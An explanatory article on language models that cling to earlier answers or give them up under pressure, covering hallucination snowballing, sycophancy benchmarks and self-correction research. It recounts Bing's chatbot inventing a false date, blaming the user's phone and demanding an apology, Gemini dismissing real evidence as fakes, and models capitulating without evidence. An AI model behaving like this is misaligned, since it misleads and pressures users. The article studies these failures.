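# When Language Models Stick to Their Earlier Answers: Over-Stubbornness and Commitment in Dialogue

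## What counts as too stubborn

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use these models to answer questions over many turns of conversation. When a user disputes an answer, the model can err by keeping it or by changing it. Over-stubbornness means keeping an earlier answer when the evidence now available warrants changing it. The opposite failure, called capitulation or factual sycophancy, is giving up an answer because someone objects, without evidence that warrants the change. "Stubborn" here describes what a model writes and implies nothing about feelings. Psychologists study a human counterpart called belief perseverance.

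An early case made the news in February 2023, when Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the exchange from a Reddit post. A user asked where the new Avatar film was showing, and the chatbot replied that the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the current date, the chatbot correctly gave 12 February 2023. The user pointed out that 2022 was then in the past. The chatbot changed the date to 12 February 2022 but still claimed the film was not out. The user's phone showed 2023, so the chatbot suggested that the phone had a virus or the wrong settings. It finally told the user to apologise or start a new chat "with a better attitude".

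Willison considered whether the screenshots were a prank but thought they were genuine because they matched what other testers were posting. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, asked Microsoft about the replies, and a spokesperson said the system might make mistakes during the preview. Later that month, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session, saying that very long chats can "confuse the underlying chat model".

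Almost three years later, a much stronger model also disputed the year. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, the model's training text ran only through 2024, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the details that supposedly gave them away. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model accepted the date and apologised.

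Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, described a clip from September 2026 in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled out "seventeen", counted three e's instead of four, and stuck to three when the user repeatedly objected. An OpenAI employee explained that voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could have passed the question to a stronger model but did not. Such exchanges illustrate the behavior that needs explaining, but people share them because they are funny, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens.

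### How a chat model comes to read its own answers

A chat model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It reads all the text so far, called its context, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

When the user sends another message, the model receives the whole conversation again (or as much of it as fits), including its own replies, and continues from that text. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) point out that even a challenge as simple as "Are you sure?" turns the model's previous answer into new input. They add that the model has no internal measure of confidence to consult at that moment. This is probably too strong, since they also cite 2022 work by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, who found that large models' estimates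 of their own correctness tracked their real accuracy to some extent. But the procedure doesn't require a model to check an old answer before building on it.

Information that isn't in a model's context has to come from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training text ends at some date, the training cut-off, and later information reaches the model only if a user or a search tool puts it into the context. According to instructions that several people extracted from Bing's chatbot and Willison reprinted, the chatbot's internal knowledge ended in 2021. If that is right, every mention of the film's release in its training text referred to a future event.

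Developers then train the model further on human preferences, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies and pick the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like those they picked. Saadat and Nemzer note that a rater who compares a defence of the model's earlier answer with an apology for it may well reward the apology, even when the earlier answer was right. RLHF should therefore push models towards capitulation more than stubbornness. Willison guessed at the time that Microsoft had skipped this step for Bing and relied on written instructions, but he had only the extracted document to go on.

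Many current models also write out their reasoning before the final answer, often in a part of the reply that the application hides by default. This reasoning becomes context for the rest of the reply, and in writing it the model may find a mistake or build a case for one. In tests of small models, *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that resistance to empty pushback and openness to correction looked like a single tendency when replies were too short for the reasoning to finish, but like two separate tendencies when replies were long enough.

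### Four cases

Most studies distinguish only four cases, based on whether the model's first answer was right and whether the model kept it after a challenge. Whether the model did well also depends on what the challenge contained, as the table shows.

| First answer | After the challenge | If nothing in the challenge gives a good reason to change | If the evidence warrants a change |
|---|---|---|---|
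| Right | Kept | Firmness | Over-stubbornness, with a lucky result |
| Right | Changed | Capitulation | Warranted update, with an unlucky result |
| Wrong | Kept | Firmness, although the answer is wrong | Over-stubbornness |
| Wrong | Changed | Capitulation, perhaps with a lucky result | Warranted update |

Firmness and over-stubbornness look the same from outside because the model repeats its answer in both cases. The difference depends on how good the reasons against the answer are. The verdict is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

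Published benchmarks disagree on how to label the cases. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) questioned three models in six languages and then applied pressure without evidence, for example by telling the model that most people disagreed. They labelled a wrong answer that the model kept "Honest Uncertainty" and a wrong answer that it changed "Uninformed Deference", which they counted as a failure. Saadat and Nemzer, whose challenges also gave no evidence, awarded one point for a change from wrong to right and none for two wrong answers. A change from a wrong answer to the right one can therefore count as a failure in the first study and earn a point in the second.

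When a model keeps a wrong answer after being challenged, neither "honest" nor "stubborn" quite fits. "Honest" is generous, because Pokharel and Agrawal recorded only whether the answer changed, not whether the model expressed any doubt. "Stubborn" is premature when the user has offered no reason to change the answer. But if the model can work out the answer for itself, "Are you sure?" gives it a chance to try again, and the result is evidence even though the question adds none. In the "seventeen" clip, the letters were already in the chatbot's own reply.

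### Why a count of changes is not enough

Saadat and Nemzer's figures show that the simplest measure of stubbornness, how rarely a model changes its answer, is incomplete. They asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?".

| Model | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 | 10 of 69 |
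| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 | 7 of 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 | 6 of 67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 | 12 of 127 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout switched between right and wrong answers almost equally often, 19 and 18 times. Claude corrected about as many answers as it made wrong, while Llama corrected twice as many as it made wrong. GPT-5.2 corrected the smallest share of its own errors, even though it changed far more answers than any other model and would rank as the least stubborn of the four by number of changes alone. Changing answers readily is evidently not the same as being open to correction, although the questions a model gets wrong on its first attempt may simply be the hard ones.

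The benchmark's summary score does not show this difference. It gives two points if the model's answers before and after the challenge are both right, one if only one is right, and none if both are wrong. This is equivalent to averaging the model's accuracy before and after the challenge. A model that changes ten right answers to wrong ones and ten wrong answers to right ones therefore gets the same score as a model with the same initial accuracy that changes nothing.

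Newer models show the same problem. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, tested models that read images as well as text. A program drew each picture and computed the correct answer from the same data, so the researchers could tell whether a model changed its answer toward or away from the correct one. They replayed each model's first answer, added an unsupported assertion from the user, and subtracted the changes that occurred in a control condition with no assertion. The assertion rarely made either Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6 give up a right answer, raising the rate by 6.2 and 10.8 percentage points respectively. The models differed more on wrong answers, where it raised the correction rate by 15.4 points for Gemini and 28.0 for Grok.

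Gemini looks more stubborn than Grok only in the adjusted figures. Before adjustment, Gemini corrected 37.5% of its wrong answers after a challenge and Grok corrected 31.3%. The gap between Gemini's raw and adjusted rates implies that it corrected about 22% of its errors when the researchers merely asked again, so the user's objection explains fewer of its corrections. Even a signed count therefore needs a control before anyone treats it as a measure of a model's character. The test also cannot show how either model responds to a good argument, because its challenges were unsupported assertions.

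### When a change is warranted

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available when the model gives it, not by whether the new answer is correct. The model can't check which answer is correct, and good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, while an unsupported assertion is sometimes true. By this standard, a model that gives a wrong answer because of a misprint in a reliable textbook has updated properly, but one that switches to the right answer because a user sounded annoyed has capitulated.

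Bayes' rule, the standard account in probability theory of how evidence should change a belief, makes the idea exact. Let H be the hypothesis that the earlier answer is right, and E the new evidence. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In words: the probability that the answer is right, given the evidence, equals the probability of seeing that evidence if the answer is right, multiplied by the probability that the answer was right before the evidence came in, and divided by the overall probability of the evidence. That last quantity adds up the two ways in which the evidence could arise:

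P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)

How much an objection should change the model's confidence depends on how P(E | H) compares with P(E | not H). If a user would object just as readily to a right answer as to a wrong one, the two are equal and the objection should not change the model's confidence. If the user offers evidence that would be very unlikely unless the answer were wrong, the probability of H should drop sharply. How far it has to drop before the answer changes depends on the starting confidence, P(H), and on whether another answer has become more probable. Some evidence only justifies expressing less confidence in the same answer, and a benchmark that records only answers will miss that kind of update.

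Nobody can assign values to these quantities in an ordinary conversation, so experimenters use cases where one side clearly has the better evidence, or they vary the strength of the evidence. Shapira and colleagues told four frontier models how often a source had been right, and the models followed the source more often when its stated record was better. Bayes' rule requires a shift in this direction, but the result does not show that the models shifted by the right amount. Shapira and colleagues also warn that training against capitulation could make models less willing to change their answers at all.

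### What a model may cling to

A model may hold to a role or position someone has assigned it. Bing's extracted instructions, for example, described the chatbot's rules as "confidential and permanent" and directed it to decline requests to change them. A model that obeys such an instruction, or argues the side of a debate an experimenter assigned it, is doing what it was told, so its persistence is poor evidence about how it treats facts.

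A model may also stick to what it learned in training. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from February 2026, gives examples from Gemini 3 Pro. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly from its search results, but its visible reasoning had treated those results, dated 2026, as possible "alternate reality or satire". It had not yet said anything in the conversation that it could be defending. Karpathy's exchange began in the same way. Any one of his screenshots could have been forged, so some suspicion was reasonable. The weak point was the model's starting assumption about the year. People nearly always use a model after its training text ends, so it should have treated a later year as likely before he showed it anything.

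The third possibility is a statement that the model made earlier in the same conversation, which is the main concern of research on over-stubbornness in dialogue. Its effect is mixed with the influence of training, since a model's first answer usually comes from what it learned there, and each new denial adds to the context. We cannot separate the two in Karpathy's story, but an experiment can do so by presenting the same question and evidence with and without the model's earlier answer in the context. If the model accepts the evidence only when its own answer is absent, the earlier answer is responsible for the refusal. Bing's dispute comes close to such a test. The chatbot had already given the right date when it claimed that the day was 12 February 2022. Training text that ended in 2021 could not have told it this false date, which served only to defend its earlier claim about the film.

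## How one false claim leads to more within a single answer

Bing's chatbot gave its false date to defend a claim from an earlier turn, but one false claim can also lead to another within a single reply. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. It snowballs when the model supports it with further false claims, even though it can identify those claims as false when asked about them separately. Researchers had usually attributed hallucinations to gaps in a model's knowledge, but a gap can't explain a claim that the same model rejects in a fresh conversation.

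### The primes, the senators and the flights

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions for GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The correct answer was always yes in the first set and always no in the other two. A model that answered wrongly therefore had to justify its answer with a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight, which the researchers could check.

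ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong, and both justified every wrong answer. The first token was Yes or No in 98.40% of ChatGPT's replies and 95.67% of GPT-4's. The researchers then extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session, without the original answer. On average across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

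One of the numbers was 9677. GPT-4 said it was not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said it was not.

ChatGPT recognised 96.6% of its invented flights as false but only 36.9% of its false factorisations, which contributed to its average of 67%. Its errors on primes therefore often look like weak arithmetic, and Zhang and colleagues did not count the unrecognised ones as snowballing. The correct answer to check questions such as "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" and "Is this a valid flight?" was No whenever the claim was false, so a model inclined to answer No would pass without any arithmetic. That inclination could explain some of GPT-4's 92.5% on primes, where it had also answered No to most of the original questions, but it can't explain the flight results, where GPT-4 first answered Yes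 and then rejected 94.3% of its own false connections.

The error rates are a poor measure of what the models had learned. A later version of the paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024), includes a rerun from March 2024, after OpenAI had updated both models. GPT-4's error rate had risen from 74.8% to 98.8% on primes and fallen from 87.0% to 52.6% on senators. When every question in a set has the same answer, a small shift in which word the model tends to start with can change its score a lot. The separate-session result was more stable. GPT-4 now recognised 93% of its false claims, and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta added in the 2024 version, recognised 94% of its own.

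### Answering before working it out

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when the model states its answer before explaining it and the problem takes more steps than the model can carry out while producing one token. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, passes the text through a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can't do extra computation before the first word of its answer when a question is hard. Theoretical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal implies that testing whether a number is prime and tracing routes through a network require too many sequential steps to complete within one token, at least above a certain problem size and if some standard conjectures in complexity theory hold.

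Neither condition is enough on its own. If the problem is simple, the first word will usually be right and the explanation can be true. If the problem is hard but the model works through it first, each step becomes context for the next and the answer can wait until the end. When both conditions hold, the first word is close to a guess, and it stays in the context. Text that opens with "No" normally goes on to justify it, so the model is likely to continue that way, even though no true justification exists if the number is prime.

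The model could still take the answer back, and GPT-4 did so in a few cases. The 2024 version suggests that training text contains few examples of this because writers remove their mistakes before they publish. (The tendency to miss errors in one's own output while correcting the same errors in someone else's, known as the self-correction blind spot, is a separate finding.)

The senator questions fit the theory less well. Answering them requires searching through remembered facts more than following a chain of steps, and Zhang and colleagues apply the mathematical result only to the prime and flight questions. The two conditions also don't explain why a model guesses when it could say that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who optimise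 for those benchmarks reward guessing.

### What step-by-step prompting left behind

If the order of answer and explanation matters, asking for the reasoning first should help. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, ChatGPT's wrong answers fell from 902 of 1,500 to 141, and GPT-4's from 1,251 to 58. GPT-4's snowballed answers fell by about 95%, from 1,086 to 55, though snowballing was still involved in 55 of its 58 remaining wrong answers.

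The remaining failures began in the middle of the reasoning. In one, ChatGPT wrote that a traveller in city E had three onward flights when there were only two, and then used the nonexistent flight in its route. In a separate session, it correctly said that this flight did not exist. A model that reasons first gives its final answer later, but each intermediate step is also a claim that later steps may build on.

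The 2024 version found two limits to the remedy. The prompt did not help Llama 2 70B, whose error rate stayed at 67%. It also worked poorly for the OpenAI models when a question combined three problems, such as three numbers or three pairs of cities. GPT-3.5 got 60% of these questions wrong and GPT-4 got 57% wrong, and on average 67% and 78% of those errors, respectively, snowballed. The researchers read the replies and found that the models had again committed to answers too early. More random sampling of tokens did not help, and neither did beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations open at once (the researchers could test this only on Llama). Some of the prime questions may be faulty, since the paper's sample question treats 2171 as prime although it equals 13 × 167.

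### Do larger models snowball more?

Zhang and colleagues chose questions likely to cause snowballing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked for it in ordinary long answers, such as biographies, and concluded that "bigger language models are less reliable". The study covered eleven open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and any reasoning mode switched off. Anthropic's Claude split each answer into single claims and checked them, mostly by web search. Chakrabarti then estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the start to the end of an answer.

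The table gives results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, a set of prompts on many topics. The figures for the end of the answer follow from the two columns before them.

| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported at the start | Relative increase by the end | Unsupported at the end | Supported over the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 37.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 51.7% |
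| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 59.3% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 68.7% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 75.2% |

Larger models start with far fewer errors, but their error rate then grows by a larger proportion, which is what Chakrabarti means by less reliable. In the ordinary sense they are more reliable, because they make fewer unsupported claims at the start, at the end and overall. The largest model is more accurate at the end of its answers than the 1.7-billion-parameter model is at the beginning. Dividing by a small starting rate also makes the increase look dramatic. In percentage points, the error rate rises most for the 4-billion-parameter model, by about 23, and by only 17 for the largest. On the other two benchmarks, the overall share of supported claims also mostly rises with size, although Qwen3's largest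 model does slightly worse than the next largest. A model with 32 billion parameters is small compared with leading models, so the trend may not extend to them.

Chakrabarti's more direct evidence for snowballing comes from neighbouring claims. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the smallest Qwen3 model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. The chance of an unsupported claim after another one fell from 80% to 50% between these models, but the chance after a supported claim fell further, from 74% to 29%. The gap between the two chances grew from 6 points to about 20 between the two smallest models and then stayed there, so the ratio's later growth comes from the falling chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one.

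Such a ratio can't show that the first error caused the second, because neighbouring claims tend to concern the same part of the subject, which the model may know poorly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, ran a better test of cause on GPT-4o. They planted an error in the first sentence of a biography, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate with the planted error (91.2% of claims supported) as without it (90.8%). Errors in neighbouring claims did correlate, but weakly (about 0.1), and the correlation vanished beyond the next claim.

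Zhao and colleagues also found that longer biographies were less accurate, with supported claims falling from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They attribute this to the model running out of facts it can recall reliably. When they asked for 400 words on a person's early life or career alone, 86.0% of the claims were supported, compared with 88.3% when they asked for 200 words on each. Running out of reliable facts could produce much of Chakrabarti's pattern without any snowballing, because if claims get less accurate towards the end of an answer, errors will cluster there.

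These results are consistent with the experiment on primes. A wrong birth date in a biography rarely requires other false claims, but the claim that 9677 is composite can only be supported by a false factorisation. Snowballing is probably more likely when the first false claim leaves the model no true way to continue.

### Measuring a fabrication against a stronger model

Chakrabarti also offers an account of why fabrications come in runs. It compares each model with a stronger one, which the paper calls the oracle, as both read the same text. For each token x that could come next, the disagreement between them is

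δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

Here p_M is the probability that the smaller model gives to the token and p_O is the probability that the stronger one gives it. A positive value means that the smaller model overrates the token by the stronger model's standard. Averaged over the tokens that the smaller model might write, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The first part is the squared bias, where the bias is the average disagreement. The second is the variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk. It measures how much the disagreement differs from one possible token to another. Suppose that the smaller model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, while the stronger model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The disagreements, using natural logarithms, are −0.47 and 0.92. Their average is 0.22, so the squared bias is only 0.05, but the variance is 0.48. The smaller model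 is close to the stronger one on average, but the disagreement depends heavily on which word the software happens to pick. Once it picks one, every later token has to follow from that word, which Chakrabarti describes as risk turning into bias.

As Qwen3 models grow from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, both the bias and the variance shrink, but the variance shrinks more slowly, so its share of the total rises from 31% to 49%. The paper argues that a model can't detect the variance because the model's own uncertainty (the entropy of its next-token probabilities) appears only in the formula for the bias. That is true by definition, but the bias, like the variance, can't be calculated without the stronger model. It would be more useful to know whether the model's uncertainty rises and falls with the variance in practice.

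At the start of the first unsupported claim in an answer, uncertainty and the variance in disagreement both jump. The extra uncertainty halves within one token, while the extra variance takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve. Software that detects fabrications by monitoring the model's uncertainty may therefore catch the first one and miss those that follow. But four or so tokens is only a few words, and in the 8-billion-parameter model the variance settles at 0.82, close to the 0.75 before the fabrication. That difference seems too small to carry an error from one claim to the next.

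Chakrabarti then intervened by adjusting the smaller model's probabilities for two tokens wherever the stronger model gave a high probability to a token that the smaller one underrated. This reduced the variance by up to half while keeping the average disagreement the same. Across six models, the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74%. For Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model, it fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. Settings meant to increase the variance did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which supports the idea that variance matters.

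The size of the effect is less certain. The Qwen3 and OLMo results rest on about 20 answers per model, and Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The method needs the stronger model at every step, so the paper presents the reduction as an upper bound, not as something a chatbot could use. Some of the stronger model's knowledge may also influence the answers, because the adjustment favours tokens on which the disagreement is close to average, and finding those tokens requires the stronger model's probabilities. The stronger model also makes mistakes. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model, the reference for the other Qwen3 models in this test, made unsupported claims about a quarter of the time on the same benchmark.

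A narrower version of the test applied the adjustment only between two consecutive fabrications and prevented 21 to 60% of the second ones. Chakrabarti had selected these cases because the second claim was unsupported, so almost any change to the text would have replaced some of those claims with supported ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the adjustment prevented 33 to 39%. But in mixed answers, that model followed an unsupported claim with a supported one half the time even without the adjustment, so this version of the test adds little evidence.

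### Models that reason before they answer

Chakrabarti left reasoning out, but many current models are trained to reason, which was Zhang and colleagues' remedy. It is unclear whether this training has ended snowballing. A direct test would take a false claim from a current model's reasoning and ask the same model about it in a new session, the method Zhang and colleagues used. Most of the recent evidence is less direct.

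Errors persist within long reasoning. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, wrote questions about internet technical standards, some of which contained deliberate errors. They then corrected a step in reasoning that had led to a false answer and let the model continue. The model accepted 71.83% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of the attempts eliminated the false answer. The false answers may have persisted because of snowballing, or because the model never learned the relevant fact and so repeated the mistake after accepting the correction. The model rechecked its own claims more often in reasoning that ended in hallucinations, so rechecking alone did not protect against them.

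Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, counted such rechecks in eight reasoning models working on mathematics problems. Over 90% of the rechecks confirmed the answer the model had just reached, and mostly under 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Everything the models wrote after their first candidate answer raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Much of this confirmation was justified, because the first answer was often right. The 2% is a share of all rechecks, including those of right answers, so it understates how often the models fixed wrong answers.

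More reasoning reduces a model's errors in some tests and increases them in others. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 on small artificial worlds whose facts the researchers controlled. Extended reasoning reduced errors about what the models could observe, from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus. But it increased errors about what would happen next, from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. The paper suggests that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), more reasoning reduced hallucinations in Grok-3 mini but increased them in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, found more hallucinations in reasoning models than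 in others, but a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate. Training may explain some of these differences. According to a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), using only reinforcement learning or only training on worked examples tends to add hallucinations, while using both can reduce them.

A reasoning model might also settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. If so, moving the answer to the end would change little. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations to predict whether they would call a tool, such as a search engine. The classifier could sometimes predict this before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to push the decision the other way, the decision flipped in 7 to 79% of cases,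 depending on the model and the benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. This resembles GPT-4's false factorisation, except that the commitment does not appear in the text.

Other studies find that the commitment comes later. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of reasoning. Models typically made several tentative guesses before settling on one answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found no early signs of the final answer in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, though its method was weaker than that of the study it followed. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that had to decide whether to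 intervene. With reasoning off, a classifier could read the decision from the activations before the model wrote anything, but with reasoning on, it could do so reliably only near the end.

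## Why models fail to retract their own errors

A model could end a run of false claims by retracting one of them. It can do this without an objection or new information if it already has the information needed to identify the mistake. When a model doesn't retract an error, it may lack that information or fail to use it. Only the second case looks like stubbornness, so researchers have tried to distinguish the two.

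### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same mistake in two places. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model continues a reply that Tsui started for it with "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model starts a new reply. A model that corrects the user's mistake has the knowledge to correct the same mistake in its own reply.

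The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted an error, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On the school problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy was 88.4% when the error was in the user's message and 32.8% when it was in the model's own reply. The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy, 1 − 0.328/0.884 = 0.629, or about 63%.

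The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%, but the models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply and Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also be large just because a model is weak. Llama 3.1 8B has a blind spot of 89% on the hardest problems, where it corrected 18.1% of the user's errors and 2.0% of its own. The gap is 16 percentage points, compared with 56 points for Haiku on the school problems.

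The two conditions differ in where the error appears in the conversation as well as in its source. A user's message containing a wrong answer looks like a request to check it, whereas the model can stop after a wrong answer in its own reply because the reply looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of position from that of the speaker's role.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other versions, they kept the request the same but also repeated the claim as a user message, a tool's output or a note in the system's memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the most effective of these versions raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. In a control with Qwen2.5 72B, repeating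 the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, so repetition alone was not enough. Each combination had just 30 cases, all of them errors the model had failed to flag unprompted.

Relabelling did not significantly change how often the final answer was right, because the models often recomputed the correct value without mentioning the mistake. In those cases, the false claim stayed in the reasoning with nothing to mark it as wrong.

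### What "Wait" reveals

Tsui also found that adding "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the three sets of problems.

| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's reply, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
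| Model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

The word "Wait" contains no information about what the mistake is or where it is, so the correction has to come from what the model already knows. The model can fix the error but usually doesn't start to. "Wait" and "But" are correction markers, words that often introduce a change of mind, and they also keep the model from stopping.

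Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. That is a real risk, since GPT-5.2 gave up many right answers when asked only "Are you sure?"

Chen and colleagues argue that the role label matters more than the word "Wait", because starting a user message with "Wait" mostly worked no better than leaving it out. This is compatible with Tsui's result, because Tsui added "Wait" as the next word of the model's own reply.

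Reasoning models had a small blind spot in Tsui's tests, and sometimes a negative one, meaning they corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Some produce the marker on their own, as QwQ-32B did when it began 72.5% of its continuations on the school problems with "Wait". Qwen3-14B gives the cleanest comparison because users can switch its reasoning mode on and off. Averaged over the three sets, it recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own reply with reasoning off, 84.3% with reasoning on, and 86.8% with reasoning off and "Wait" added. The parameters are the same in all three cases, so missing knowledge can't explain the 11.7%.

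A small blind spot can mean either that a model catches most of its errors or that it misses the same errors wherever they appear. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models' rechecks nearly always confirm the first answer, and that the models recheck more on easy problems than on hard ones.

### Errors that models really make

Tsui planted the errors to control them, so 64.5% is not an estimate of how often chatbots leave mistakes uncorrected in ordinary use. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and not corrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The models could have caught these errors the first time, but may have lacked the ability to correct many of the others.

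*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder for them to correct. In its tests, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. If this pattern is general, then as models improve, a larger share of their uncorrected errors will come from missing knowledge and a smaller share from the blind spot.

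### Knowing, believing and admitting

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, also used models' own errors, but kept only those the model had the knowledge to recognise. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, or a child of Joe Jackson. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the first question, they asked it separately where Hillary Clinton was born, and kept the wrong answer only if the model's reply contradicted it.

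They then put the answer back into the model's reply and let the model continue. Another model judged whether the first model retracted the answer, which meant acknowledging the error immediately and unprompted, with or without giving a better answer. On the birthplace questions, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 25.8% of its wrong answers, Olmo 2 7B 13.2% and Qwen2.5 7B 11.2%. On the questions about celebrities' parents, the rates were 14.8%, 1.5% and 2.9%. Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53.0% on the birthplace questions, but still failed to retract nearly half of its recognisable errors.

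The models had the relevant facts, so ignorance can't explain these failures. Two possibilities remain. The model might register the answer as wrong but not retract it, or it might treat the answer as true at that moment, even though it would reject it if asked separately.

To test whether models recognize the errors they don't retract or believe their wrong answers, Yang and Jia trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, using right and wrong answers to unrelated trivia questions. They applied these classifiers just after each of the model's own answers to score how far the model treated the answer as true. If the model recognized errors it didn't retract, those answers should still have scored low. The score separated right answers from wrong ones poorly but predicted retraction much better. The model's uncertainty about its answer hardly predicted retraction. Yang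 and Jia conclude that the model momentarily believes its wrong answer and isn't hiding that it knows better.

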